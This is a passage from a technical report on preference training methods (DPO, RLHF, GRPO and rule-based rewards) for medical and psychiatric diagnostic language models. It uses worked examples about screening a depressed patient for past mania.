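P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the case, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice because there are too many possible answers. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

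r(x, y) = β log( P*(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same case. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of P* gives the DPO loss:

margin = β log( P(chosen) / P_ref(chosen) ) − β log( P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected) )

loss = −log σ(margin)

DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with log-probability ratios in place of rewards. DPO needs only two models, the one being trained and the reference, and neither has to generate answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

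In this solution, β controls how close the best model stays to the reference model. If one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, the best model's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second are e^(1/β) times the reference model's. That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so with a small β the raters' preferences can override what the model learned in SFT.

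The gradient of the loss, which determines each update, is:

−β × σ(−margin) × ( ∇ log P(chosen) − ∇ log P(rejected) )

Gradient descent on the DPO loss pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(−margin) gives more weight to pairs that the model still gets wrong. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is 0, compared with 0.88 for a margin of −2 and 0.12 for a margin of 2. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

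### Likelihood displacement

Suppose the chosen answer includes a question about mania, the rejected one doesn't, and β is 0.1. Here are two possible results of training on this pair.

| | Reference model | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −45 | −42 | −47 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −38 | −40 | −48 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

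In result A, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 3 and the rejected one's falls by 2, so the margin is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. In result B, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 10, so the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 10) = 0.8. Result B has the lower loss, even though the chosen answer, which follows the procedure, is now only 14% as probable as before training.

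DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the DPO loss does not depend on which ones. If the preferred answer asks about mania and the rejected one does not, the model may now ask in different words, which is harmless because any exact wording of a long answer is very improbable anyway. But it may instead have found another way to skip the question, which is harmful.

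The simplest experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Another experiment used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. Clinicians could create the same situation by comparing two answers that both ask about mania and choosing the better-phrased one.

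The loss allows this partly because Z(x) cancels, so the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, not on the level of either. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to this missing normalisation and proposes adding a term to the loss to compensate.

Razin and colleagues explain why training so often lowers the probability of both answers. If the model represents the two answers similarly, an update that lowers the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one. They measure this similarity with the CHES score, which compares the sums of the model's internal vectors for the two answers. They sorted pairs from a general chat dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number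 of edits separating the two texts did not predict the effect, so developers can't spot the risky pairs by reading them.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" that adds to this. Lowering the probability of an already improbable answer concentrates probability on the model's most likely output and reduces it for everything else, including the chosen answer. The effect grows late in training, when the rejected answers have become very improbable. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the problem to the updates on rejected answers, and reduces it with an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the loss.

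DPO can make chosen answers more likely, as it did in the low-scoring groups in Razin and colleagues' experiment. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that some researchers have concluded that DPO inevitably makes them less likely, because the average drop in log-probability equals a KL divergence, which can't be negative. This is true of answers drawn at random from the reference model, since any model that moves away from the reference must give those answers a lower log-probability on average. It doesn't have to be true of chosen answers, because they aren't a random sample.

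Displacement matters most where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and suggests displacement as a reason. Diagnostic procedures also allow few correct answers, because most departures from them are errors.

The repairs change either the data or the loss:

- Filtering: Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling.
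- An added SFT term: this rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer probable. It also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised the rate less than filtering did.
- A different penalty for leaving the reference model: *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves a condition that the penalty must meet to limit displacement, but not that meeting it is enough. Most of its tests used one model and one dataset.
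- A modified loss: *DPO-Shift* (2025) proposes one after finding that displacement also affects test cases that were not in the training data.

Switching to reinforcement learning does not necessarily prevent displacement either, since *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found it in GRPO too. Whatever the method, a falling loss is poor evidence that a model has learned a procedure. Developers should also track the probability of the chosen answers, and sample new answers to count how often the model asks the required questions.

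### Online and offline pairs

Developers collect a fixed set of offline pairs before training. The model generates online pairs as it trains, and raters or a reward model then label them.

Suppose clinicians write rejected answers that diagnose major depression from a PHQ-9 total of 12. If the model rarely makes that mistake, training on these answers teaches it little. Its main weakness may be an error that no clinician thought to include, such as scoring "most nights this week" as more than half the days. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows in a theoretical analysis that DPO gets no signal about an answer that never appears in the pairs. A real model generalises to some extent from similar answers, but this is less dependable than training on the error itself. Rejected answers that the model would hardly ever write also make the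 squeezing effect worse.

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) compared the two kinds of pairs in counselling in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*. They worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to write seven principles for a good reply to a client, such as empathy, clarity and support for the client's autonomy. They used twenty language models to generate four replies to each of about 26,000 client messages, and GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. Replies whose average scores differed by at least one point were paired, which gave about 34,000 pairs for training.

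They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, either on these fixed pairs or in repeated rounds. In each round the current model wrote eight replies per message, and a reward model trained on the fixed pairs picked the best and worst. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's reply better than its own.

| Model | No length limit | Told to match GPT-4o's length |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 29.3% | 18.5% |
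| DPO on offline pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| DPO on online pairs, repeated rounds | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Much of the gain seems to come from the repetition. In a separate test with a single round of online pairs, the 8B model only matched the best result from offline pairs, although its performance was steadier during training. A 3B model did benefit from a single round.

GPT-4o supplied the training labels and also judged the results, so the win rates partly measure how well the model learned GPT-4o's preferences. Better evidence comes from two professional therapists who compared 200 pairs of replies and also preferred the trained model overall. The reward model also depends on GPT-4o. It picked the reply labelled as better in about 98% of test pairs, but in a sample of 200 pairs the therapists agreed with the labels only 88.5% of the time on average, and with each other 87% of the time. The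 test pairs were probably easier, since they contained only the best and worst reply to each message. Even so, the reward model has probably learned some of GPT-4o's judgements that therapists would dispute.

Sampling pairs from the model does not prevent displacement. The refusal pairs that made Llama-3 less safe were its own answers.

### Medical models trained with RLHF

In *Zhongjing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the full RLHF procedure to a 13-billion-parameter Chinese medical model. Six annotators, all physicians or medical postgraduates, ranked the model's answers for 20,000 items, usually four at a time, and another expert settled disagreements. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings, then used it to train the language model with PPO.

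RLHF improved safety and response length most. It improved "professionalism" only slightly. This category includes asking the patient for missing information when needed, which is the criterion closest to procedure adherence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model was already good at this after SFT. GPT-4 judged professionalism, and human experts judged safety.

*IvyGPT* (2023) and *PrivMedChat* (2026) are also medical dialogue models trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and *PrivMedChat* adds formal privacy protection to each stage. *ChiMed-GPT* (2023) uses the term "RLHF" for a simpler method, rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers, the reward model picks the best, and SFT continues on the chosen answers. Its reward data assumed that a doctor's answer was best, followed by those of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older medical model. No one had to compare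 the answers, so the reward model could learn to recognise a doctor's style without learning what makes an answer correct.

Medical and counselling models trained with RLHF or DPO are rare. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, found RLHF in 3 of the 20 systems they reviewed. In their review of diagnostic models, Zhou and colleagues counted 92 studies that applied SFT to medical text or to text with images. They gave no total for RLHF, but their overview table lists only four examples, even though they count DPO as a form of RLHF. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* sorted 35 studies into three groups, none of them for preference training, though this may have been outside the review's scope. Most of the RLHF examples come from medical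 or counselling dialogue, which is a different task from checking whether a patient meets a list of diagnostic criteria.

### Which step was wrong

A comparison of two complete assessments records which one the clinician preferred, but not why. Suppose the first asks about mania but scores the patient's sleep item too high, and the second scores sleep correctly but never asks about mania. The clinician rightly chooses the first, because the missing question is the more serious error. DPO then raises the probability of the whole first assessment, including the wrong sleep score, and lowers that of the second, including the correct sleep score. These side effects can cancel out over many pairs, but only if sleep errors are no more common in the chosen assessments than in the rejected ones.

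One remedy is to build pairs from the procedure so that the two answers are identical up to the error. The shared opening then drops out of the gradient, so the update begins at the first word that differs. But several papers on displacement attribute it to pairs that are too similar, so developers using this method should check that the chosen answers are not becoming less likely.

Raters can also compare one turn of a conversation at a time, as they did for Zhongjing. This narrows down where an error is, but it can hide omissions. For example, every turn of an interview may be reasonable even though the model never asks about mania. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *PRMB* about cognitive behavioural therapy, where some violations of the process emerge only over several sessions. Their benchmark tests reward models on 118 cases of six sessions each, and every prompt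 includes a summary of earlier sessions.

### Length and tone

Anything that raters tend to prefer raises the reward, whether or not it relates to diagnosis. Suppose that, when two answers are otherwise equal, clinicians choose the warmer one 70% of the time and the one that asks about mania 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, warmth then adds 0.85 to the reward and the question about mania adds 0.41. If the two effects add up, then in 61% of comparisons clinicians will prefer a warm answer that skips the question to a cool one that asks it.

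Sometimes this is part of the instructions to raters. Under Zhongjing's criteria, "cold or overly brief language is unacceptable", and response length was among the measures that increased most after RLHF. The criteria rank safety and accuracy above tone, but tone can still decide between two answers that are equally safe and accurate.

In the counselling experiment, clarity and conciseness formed one of the seven principles, so a long reply could offset a low score there with high scores on the other six. The model trained on offline pairs won 72.9% of comparisons when it could write at any length, but only 49.3% when told to match the length of GPT-4o's replies. Without a length limit, the therapists also found the best model's replies less clear than GPT-4o's. Developers can reduce this bias toward long replies by removing pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, and the PRMB team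 excluded answers of extreme length for this reason.

Tone is harder to filter out. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their model's strengths with the case of a client who feared that people were poisoning her and that her family would kill her. They rate their model's reply above GPT-4o's because it acknowledges her feelings in more detail and invites her to explore what triggers the fears. Both replies ask about her other symptoms in general terms, but not how long the fears have lasted, whether she has taken any drugs or heard voices, or whether she is safe. Training on this pair would therefore not teach a model to ask those questions.

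## Turning a diagnostic procedure into preference pairs

A diagnostic flowchart is a firmer basis for preference pairs than clinicians' overall impressions, which an answer's tone and length can sway. Developers can turn the flowchart into rules, score candidate answers against them, and use the scores to decide which answer to mark as chosen.

Two research teams in China tried turning diagnostic procedures into preference pairs in 2024, using models of about 7 billion parameters that newer models have since surpassed. Their results are mainly of historical interest, but anyone who builds such pairs still has to decide how to score a single reply in a procedure that takes many turns, and what to use as the rejected answer.

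### Scoring a reply against a flowchart

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, called their method preference learning from process feedback (PLPF). They noticed that medical chatbots tended either to diagnose too early or to keep asking questions without reaching a diagnosis, and they blamed the preference data. Some physicians collect all the information before diagnosing, while others suggest a likely diagnosis early and test it with further questions. Both styles are reasonable, but annotators with different habits will disagree about whether to choose or reject an early diagnosis, so a model that learns from both gets no consistent signal about when to stop asking. This was their reason for imposing a single flowchart, though they didn't test the explanation by training on one style alone.

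Six rules were drawn from the flowchart. Three are goals: verify the patient's condition, tell the patient the likely disease or the tests needed to confirm it, and explain the treatment options. The other three constrain how the doctor pursues these goals, for example by requiring the doctor to answer the patient's questions instead of refusing. Annotators scored segments of online consultations on each rule, from 0 (not followed) to 2 (fully followed). Of the resulting 2,400 samples, 1,800 were used to train a rule-evaluation model and 600 to test it.

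The score of a conversation is a weighted sum of its rule scores. A goal's weight starts at 1. Each unmet earlier goal multiplies it by 0.1, and each unmet constraint multiplies it by 0.8. Constraints have a weight of 0.1. If one reply asks about symptoms and another diagnoses at once, neither mentions treatment, and both satisfy the constraints equally, the first scores higher because the second skips an earlier goal.

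| | Asks about symptoms | Diagnoses at once |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying the condition | 2 | 0 |
| Giving a diagnosis | 0 | 2 |
| Sum with equal weights | 2 | 2 |
| Sum with PLPF's weights | 2 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, the replies score the same. With PLPF's weights, the reply that asks a question scores clearly higher, because a diagnosis earns little credit when the doctor has not verified anything.

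A question's benefit may also appear only later in the conversation, so the method includes later scores in the question's total. It adds the conversation's score after the next exchange, multiplied by 0.65, then the score after the following one, multiplied by 0.65², and so on. If the doctor who asked about symptoms makes a well-founded diagnosis in the next exchange, the conversation then scores 4, and the question's total rises from 2 to 4.6 (2 + 0.65 × 4).

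To build preference pairs, the team cut 4,000 real consultations at random points. For each, one candidate was the doctor's actual reply and the rest of the conversation, and ChatGPT wrote the other in the style of a different doctor. The evaluator scored both, and the team used the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences for DPO training. The real doctors' candidates scored higher in only about 55% of the comparisons, so the model could not have learned much by preferring one source's style.

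The evaluator was the weak point, matching the annotators' exact score on only 62.1% of the test samples. It reached 88.3% on a looser measure that penalised only mistaking a 2 for a 0 or the reverse. Averaging five predictions and discarding close pairs removes some of the random error but not a consistent bias. One remedy is to train the evaluator on clinicians' preferences too. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated environment for psychiatric encounters, had clinicians pick the best of five candidate gradings in uncertain cases, which gave 3,823 preference pairs for training its grading model.

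The weighting also lets a doctor get full credit for the diagnosis without asking the patient for any information. An earlier goal counts as met if it scores at least 1, and the annotation guide gives a 1 to doctors who ask for nothing but make good use of what the patient volunteers. This is a problem because few depressed patients will volunteer that they had a manic episode twenty years ago.

### Results with standardised patients

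Dou and colleagues tested the models on 72 cases from a Chinese textbook. GPT-4 played each patient from a detailed script, and the model had five rounds to ask questions and reach a diagnosis. Two physicians scored each conversation against a checklist of key symptoms, key tests and diseases.

| Model | Key symptoms | Key tests | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan, SFT | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
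| Baichuan, PLPF | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen, SFT | 15.9% | 30.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, PLPF | 25.9% | 44.1% | 54.4% |

With so few cases, each diagnosis score is uncertain by about 11 points either way, but the gain is large and appears on both base models. Much of the gain comes from the weighting. When the team gave every rule the same weight, the Baichuan model's diagnosis score was 42.6% instead of 56.7%. With the original weights, looking ahead by extending the trajectory from one reply to three raised the score from 47.7% to 56.7%, but with equal weights it made almost no difference.

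The models still followed the procedure poorly. The best model named the right disease in more than half the cases after asking about only a quarter of the key symptoms. The five-round limit explains part of this, but a clinician who asked about so few key symptoms would often be guessing.

The results also give little information about psychiatry. Only 8 of the 72 cases were psychiatric, and the paper reports them together with gynaecology and paediatrics. The checklist for one of them, a 36-year-old woman with an anxiety disorder, has no item for suicidal thoughts, even though her script includes an answer about them. The flowchart requires the doctor to verify the patient's condition but does not specify what to verify for depression as opposed to appendicitis.

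### RuleAlign and the choice of rejected answers

In *RuleAlign*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote more specific rules, one for each of 32 urological diseases. Every rule covers symptoms, examination results, medical history and diagnosis, in that order. It also lists the symptoms, tests and history that matter for that disease, and the order in which to request the tests.

GPT-4 Turbo turned written urology questions and answers into dialogues, then rewrote them to follow the rules, producing 2,267 for training and 107 for testing. Specialists reviewed a hundred of the dialogues and approved nearly 70%. The chosen answers in the preference pairs came from these dialogues, so if the sample was typical, about three in ten dialogues contained something a urologist would not accept.

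For plain DPO, the team used the SFT model's own reply as the rejected answer. This requires no annotation, but it assumes that the reference reply is always better. After SFT, many of the model's replies are about as good as the reference, and DPO then lowers the probability of a good question because its wording differs from the reference.

The table shows how closely each model's next turn matched the reference. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words the two texts share in the same order, and BLEU is based on shorter runs of words they share.

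| Model (ROUGE-L / BLEU) | SFT | Plain DPO | RuleAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 38.8 / 20.1 | 37.8 / 18.8 | 39.3 / 19.9 |
| Huatuo-II-7B | 39.2 / 20.2 | 37.5 / 18.3 | 39.7 / 20.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 25.3 / 11.4 | 38.0 / 18.1 | 39.2 / 19.5 |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT on two of the three models. It helped Qwen mainly by stopping it from writing long after it had finished its turn, which had made the SFT version's outputs five times as long as the reference.

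RuleAlign changes only the rejected answers, in two ways:

- Filtering for dissimilarity: the SFT model writes several replies, and the one with the lowest BLEU score against the reference becomes the rejected answer, provided the score is below a threshold.
- Disrupting the order: the rejected answer is a reply that the doctor has already given, or one that belongs later in the dialogue.

Filtering by BLEU makes it less likely that the rejected answer is as good as the chosen one, but BLEU measures wording, not meaning. "Any blood in your urine?" and "Have you noticed your urine turning red?" share few words, so the filter could mark a correct question as rejected. Disrupting the order reflects the diagnostic procedure more closely, since the rejected answer is a sensible reply at the wrong moment.

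The gains over SFT were small except on Qwen, and on Baichuan the BLEU score was slightly lower than with SFT. On Qwen, using either strategy alone scored about the same as plain DPO on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, and only combining them added about a point.

These metrics measure text overlap, not adherence. A model loses points for requesting the right test in different words, but very few for naming the wrong test in the reference's phrasing. The ranking changed in a separate test with 44 simulated patients. On "diagnostic logicality", which covers reasoning from the available information to an accurate diagnosis, SFT scored 20.5, while plain DPO and RuleAlign tied at 31.8. RuleAlign was slightly ahead in collecting information, at 17.3 against 15.7 for plain DPO and 15.1 for SFT. Plain DPO therefore improved the diagnoses even though it had looked harmful on text overlap, and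 RuleAlign's redesigned rejected answers added little to that improvement.

### A pair with one skipped question

The disrupted order would work as follows in a depression interview with the same 43-year-old woman, whose PHQ-9 total is 16. The model has checked every other requirement for the diagnosis, but nobody has asked about past mania or hypomania. Both answers open with "Thank you, that helps. Your answers fit a depressive episode."

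| | How the answer continues |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Before I name a diagnosis, I need to ask about one more thing. Have you ever had several days in a row when your mood was unusually high or irritable, you had far more energy than usual, and you needed much less sleep? |
| Rejected | The diagnosis is major depressive disorder, which is common and usually responds well to treatment. Talking therapy and medication can both help, and many people use them together. I can explain what each of them involves, and then we can decide where to start. |

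The rejected answer's only fault is that it skips the question. It would be a good reply if the patient had already been asked and had said no. The two answers are equally kind, their lengths are 43 and 44 words, and the diagnosis may well be right for this patient. To prefer the chosen answer, the model has to connect the missing exclusion with the decision to keep asking.

The SFT model would hardly ever write a random wrong answer, such as one that diagnoses panic disorder or recommends a knee X-ray. A pair with such an answer as the rejected one would therefore teach the model nothing about the error it is likely to make, which is to diagnose depression too early.

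A model trained only on pairs like this could learn that questions are always better than diagnoses, and would end up with the endless questioning that Dou and colleagues complained about. The same interview should therefore supply at least two more pairs. If the woman says no, the chosen answer gives the diagnosis and the rejected answer asks another question about mania. If she says yes, the chosen answer asks how long the episode lasted and how it affected her life, and the rejected answer diagnoses major depressive disorder.

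A vague precaution also makes a useful rejected answer. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark, separates responses that request specific information, such as past manic episodes or substance use, from those that only add a phrase like "further evaluation is needed". A model can easily learn to attach that phrase to every diagnosis, so developers should include pairs in which the preferred answer asks for the specific information and the rejected one only adds the phrase.

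### Does isolating the error work?

Several later projects have built rejected answers around a single known error. In dermatology, *Mind the Rarities* (2026) used 10,308 pairs in which the rejected answer had either a wrong diagnosis or the right diagnosis with flawed reasoning. The second kind is important for teaching procedures because the model can't tell the two answers apart by their diagnosis. For drug interactions, *MARD* (2026) identified the SFT model's four most common errors and used a program to insert them into the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) did something similar for medical images, with one type of error per pair. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) selected mathematical solutions that were sound except for one logical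 error.

Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test for interviews in *ALFA*. They took follow-up questions from a public medical forum and had a large language model rewrite each one to be better or worse in a single respect, such as clarity, diagnostic relevance or not leading the patient towards an answer. In another version of the data, the rewritten questions were better or worse overall. They then measured how often a fixed diagnosis program chose the right answer to 302 multiple-choice questions after the trained model had interviewed a simulated patient.

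The 3-billion-parameter model reached 87.7% with separate attributes and 83.8% with coarse pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 88.1% and 85.8%. Part of the difference may come from how the team combined the attributes, by training one model per attribute and averaging the weights. When they instead trained a single model on the pooled pairs, as they would for coarse pairs, the advantage of separate attributes shrank to 1.2 points for the smaller model, or about four questions, but was three points for the larger one. Judges rated the questions from both versions about equally good, so the benefit, if real, appeared only in the diagnoses.

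Leaving out the pairs about leading questions lowered the smaller model's accuracy the most, from 87.7% to 81.8%. This is relevant to psychiatry, where a question like "You've never had a manic episode, have you?" encourages the patient to say no. But Li and colleagues varied only the quality of the questions asked, so their pairs do not cover failing to ask a required question.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, or CAPS, tried to check that each pair really is about its criterion. One language-model judge scores the answers for compliance with the criterion, and another scores their overall quality without seeing it. For each pair, the method then calculates:

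attribution ratio = criterion gap / max(criterion gap, overall gap)

If the chosen answer leads by 6 points on the criterion and 3 overall, the ratio is 1. If it leads by 3 on the criterion and 6 overall, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests that something other than the criterion makes it better. The method discards this second pair because its ratio is below 0.6.

On a Chinese legal benchmark, CAPS raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 41.3 to 47.9, while pairs drawn at random from the same pool of answers lowered it to 33.4. The random pairs often had the legally correct answer on the rejected side, so they were a weaker baseline than pairs with random wrong answers on that side. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, 2,000 CAPS pairs raised the model's score from 41.5 to 45.3, but 35,000 general-purpose pairs labelled by people had raised it to 45.2. The criteria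 therefore reduced the number of pairs needed but didn't produce a better model. Each result comes from a single training run.

CAPS also has a drawback for exclusion questions, because it keeps a pair only if the judge who can't see the criterion also prefers the chosen answer. In the depression example, that judge might well prefer the reassuring diagnosis, and CAPS would then discard the pair. This filter works for criteria whose violation is easy to notice, but a skipped question about mania is dangerous because the answer reads well without it.

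The two answers in a pair should not be too similar. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) applied DPO to pairs of software commands that differed by only a few tokens. The updates became very weak because the gradients of two nearly identical answers almost cancel, and the pairs also caused likelihood displacement. Cancellation is less of a risk for the depression pair, whose answers share an opening and then diverge completely. It would be a much greater risk for a pair of long written assessments that differ only in "present" and "absent".

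How much any of this matters is disputed. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that better chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, whereas changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Their analysis gives the model that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that the chosen and rejected answers to a case are drawn independently:

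P(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x) × ( W(y | x) / L(y | x) )^(1/β)

W is the probability of answer y among the chosen answers to case x, and L is its probability among the rejected ones. Training changes the weight of y based only on the ratio of W to L. An answer equally common in both sets keeps its original weight, while one that is common among the chosen answers and rare among the rejected ones gains weight. Two very different sets of rejected answers can therefore train nearly the same model if they differ only in answers that are rare among the chosen ones.

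This fits RuleAlign's small gains, and it suggests that correcting the dialogues that failed expert review might have helped more than redesigning the rejected answers. But the experiments varied overall quality on general tasks and did not test whether a model learns to ask a particular required question. To teach that, the rejected answers have to omit the question, because otherwise the ratio carries no information about it. Developers should get the chosen answers right first and then use rejected answers with the omissions the model is likely to make.

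### Preferences at each step

PLPF and RuleAlign use rules to decide which reply is better, whereas Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*, use the final diagnosis. Their model, DxDirector-7B, starts from a vague complaint and works through the case in steps. At each step it reasons about what information it needs and poses a question, which it either answers from its own knowledge or passes to a physician, who might examine the patient or order a test.

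After SFT on 10,178 worked cases, the team built step-level preferences as follows:

1. At a given step, the model writes three alternative strategies, each consisting of its reasoning and the next question.
2. It continues from each strategy to a final answer.
3. A strategy earns 10 divided by the number of requests to physicians if the final answer is right, and nothing if it is wrong.
4. Strategies with different rewards form pairs, with the higher one as the chosen answer.
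5. The best strategy becomes part of the case history, and the process repeats at the next step.

This gave 23,608 training samples from 2,000 cases. A DPO-based loss then raised the probability of the reasoning behind the better strategy. Because the alternatives share the same history, the comparison shows which decision led to the better result.

The finished model did well for its size. It was right on 63.5% of 1,500 real-world cases, against 46.7% for DeepSeek-V3, the best of the much larger models in the comparison (all since superseded). It needed about three requests to physicians per case, while the commercial models needed four to eight. But Xu and colleagues don't compare it with its own SFT version, so it is unclear how much the step-level preferences contributed. The model came first in 14 of 17 departments, but not in psychiatry. They attribute this to the field's dependence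 on direct contact with patients.

The reward may be another reason. Suppose the model can diagnose the 43-year-old woman after two requests, or after a third about past mania. If she has never had a manic episode, both paths end in the right diagnosis, but the shorter one earns 5 and the longer one 3.3, so the shorter one is labeled as better. The longer path is labeled as better only if the patient has had a manic episode. If one in ten patients with these symptoms has had one, nine pairs in ten will train the model to skip the question, which reverses the labels in the depression pair.

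Removing the penalty for requests would stop the reversal but would not teach the model to ask. For the nine patients without a manic history, both strategies would earn the same reward, so they would form no pair. Final diagnoses are generally a weak signal about individual questions. *PCQC* (2026) measured this on medical exam cases by generating four possible next questions at the same point and continuing eight times from each. Among the 113 cases with at least two usable questions, picking the highest-scoring question instead of a random one raised the rate of correct diagnoses by 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.1). An exclusion that rarely changes the diagnosis would have an even smaller effect, so a model will learn to check it reliably only if the training signal rewards the check itself.

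## Reinforcement learning with rewards computed from criteria and rubrics

Many recent projects keep RLHF's reinforcement learning step but replace the reward model with a score computed from written criteria. Either a program or a second language model with a rubric computes the score. For example, if clinicians want a model to ask about past mania, they can give it points for asking.

### From comparisons to computed rewards

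The RLHF objective is the same wherever the reward comes from. Preference comparisons are useful when people can recognise a better answer but can't write down what makes it better, as with a counsellor's tone. A committee has already written down the diagnostic criteria, so the reward can be computed from them. For the PHQ-9, the reward could be 1 if the model's verdict matches the diagnostic algorithm and 0 if it doesn't.

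A computed reward is also much cheaper than expert rankings like those used for Zhongjing. A program can score every answer the model writes during training, including answers with new kinds of mistakes, and it gives no extra credit for warmth or length unless someone programs it to. When the criteria change, developers can edit the program and train again, whereas existing expert rankings would still reflect the old criteria.

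Training improves only what the score covers. A program can check a verdict or a symptom count exactly, but it can't easily determine whether the model asked about mania in a way the patient understood. Judging that takes a person or a language model with a rubric, and if the language model mistakenly gives bad responses high scores, training reinforces them.

### How GRPO uses the scores

GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces PPO's critic with the average reward of a group of answers to the same case. In a group of G answers, the advantage of answer i is:

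Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a model interviews a simulated version of the 43-year-old woman four times. She has never had a manic episode, and the right diagnosis is major depressive disorder. In each interview, the model earns one point for asking about past mania, one for asking about medication and one for giving the right diagnosis.

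| Interview | Mania | Medication | Diagnosis | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if only the diagnosis earns a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked | Asked | Right | 3 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| 2 | Not asked | Asked | Right | 2 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 3 | Not asked | Not asked | Right | 1 | −1.41 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Asked | Asked | Wrong | 2 | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 2. The squared differences from it are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71. Interview 1 therefore has an advantage of 1 / 0.71, or 1.41.

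When only the diagnosis earns a point, interview 3, which included neither question, gets the same positive advantage as interview 1. If interview 4 had also reached the right diagnosis, all four rewards would be equal, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this patient.

GRPO has two weaknesses that matter for long assessments. In its basic form, it gives every token in an interview the same advantage, so training can reinforce errors in a good interview, as DPO can. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can also magnify trivial differences. If a grading model gives four interviews scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the last one has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. With a noisy grader, some of the training therefore reinforces meaningless differences in scores.

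### MedGuideX: guidelines as programs

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) computes rewards from clinical practice guidelines. Much of a guideline consists of recommendations of the form "if the patient meets these conditions, do this", which a program can execute.

The team started with 37,970 guideline documents and kept 841, of which 607 came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. A language model extracted the recommendations and turned each usable one into a decision tree, which lists the patient variables, the conditions to test and the outcome of every branch. Of 3,796 usable recommendations, 2,793 ended up as working Python functions. The PHQ-9 algorithm would look like this as a function:

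```
def phq9(scores):    # nine scores from 0 to 3
    present = [s >= 2 for s in scores[:8]] + [scores[8] >= 1]
    core = present[0] or present[1]
    count = sum(present)
    if core and count >= 5:
        return "major depression"
    if core and count >= 2:
        return "other depression"
    return "not met"
```

For the patient who scored 12, the function returns "not met". Shen and colleagues used automated checks, many of them done by a language model, to confirm that each tree matched its guideline and each function matched its tree. A function can pass these checks and still encode the guideline incorrectly, in which case every case it labels will contain the same error.
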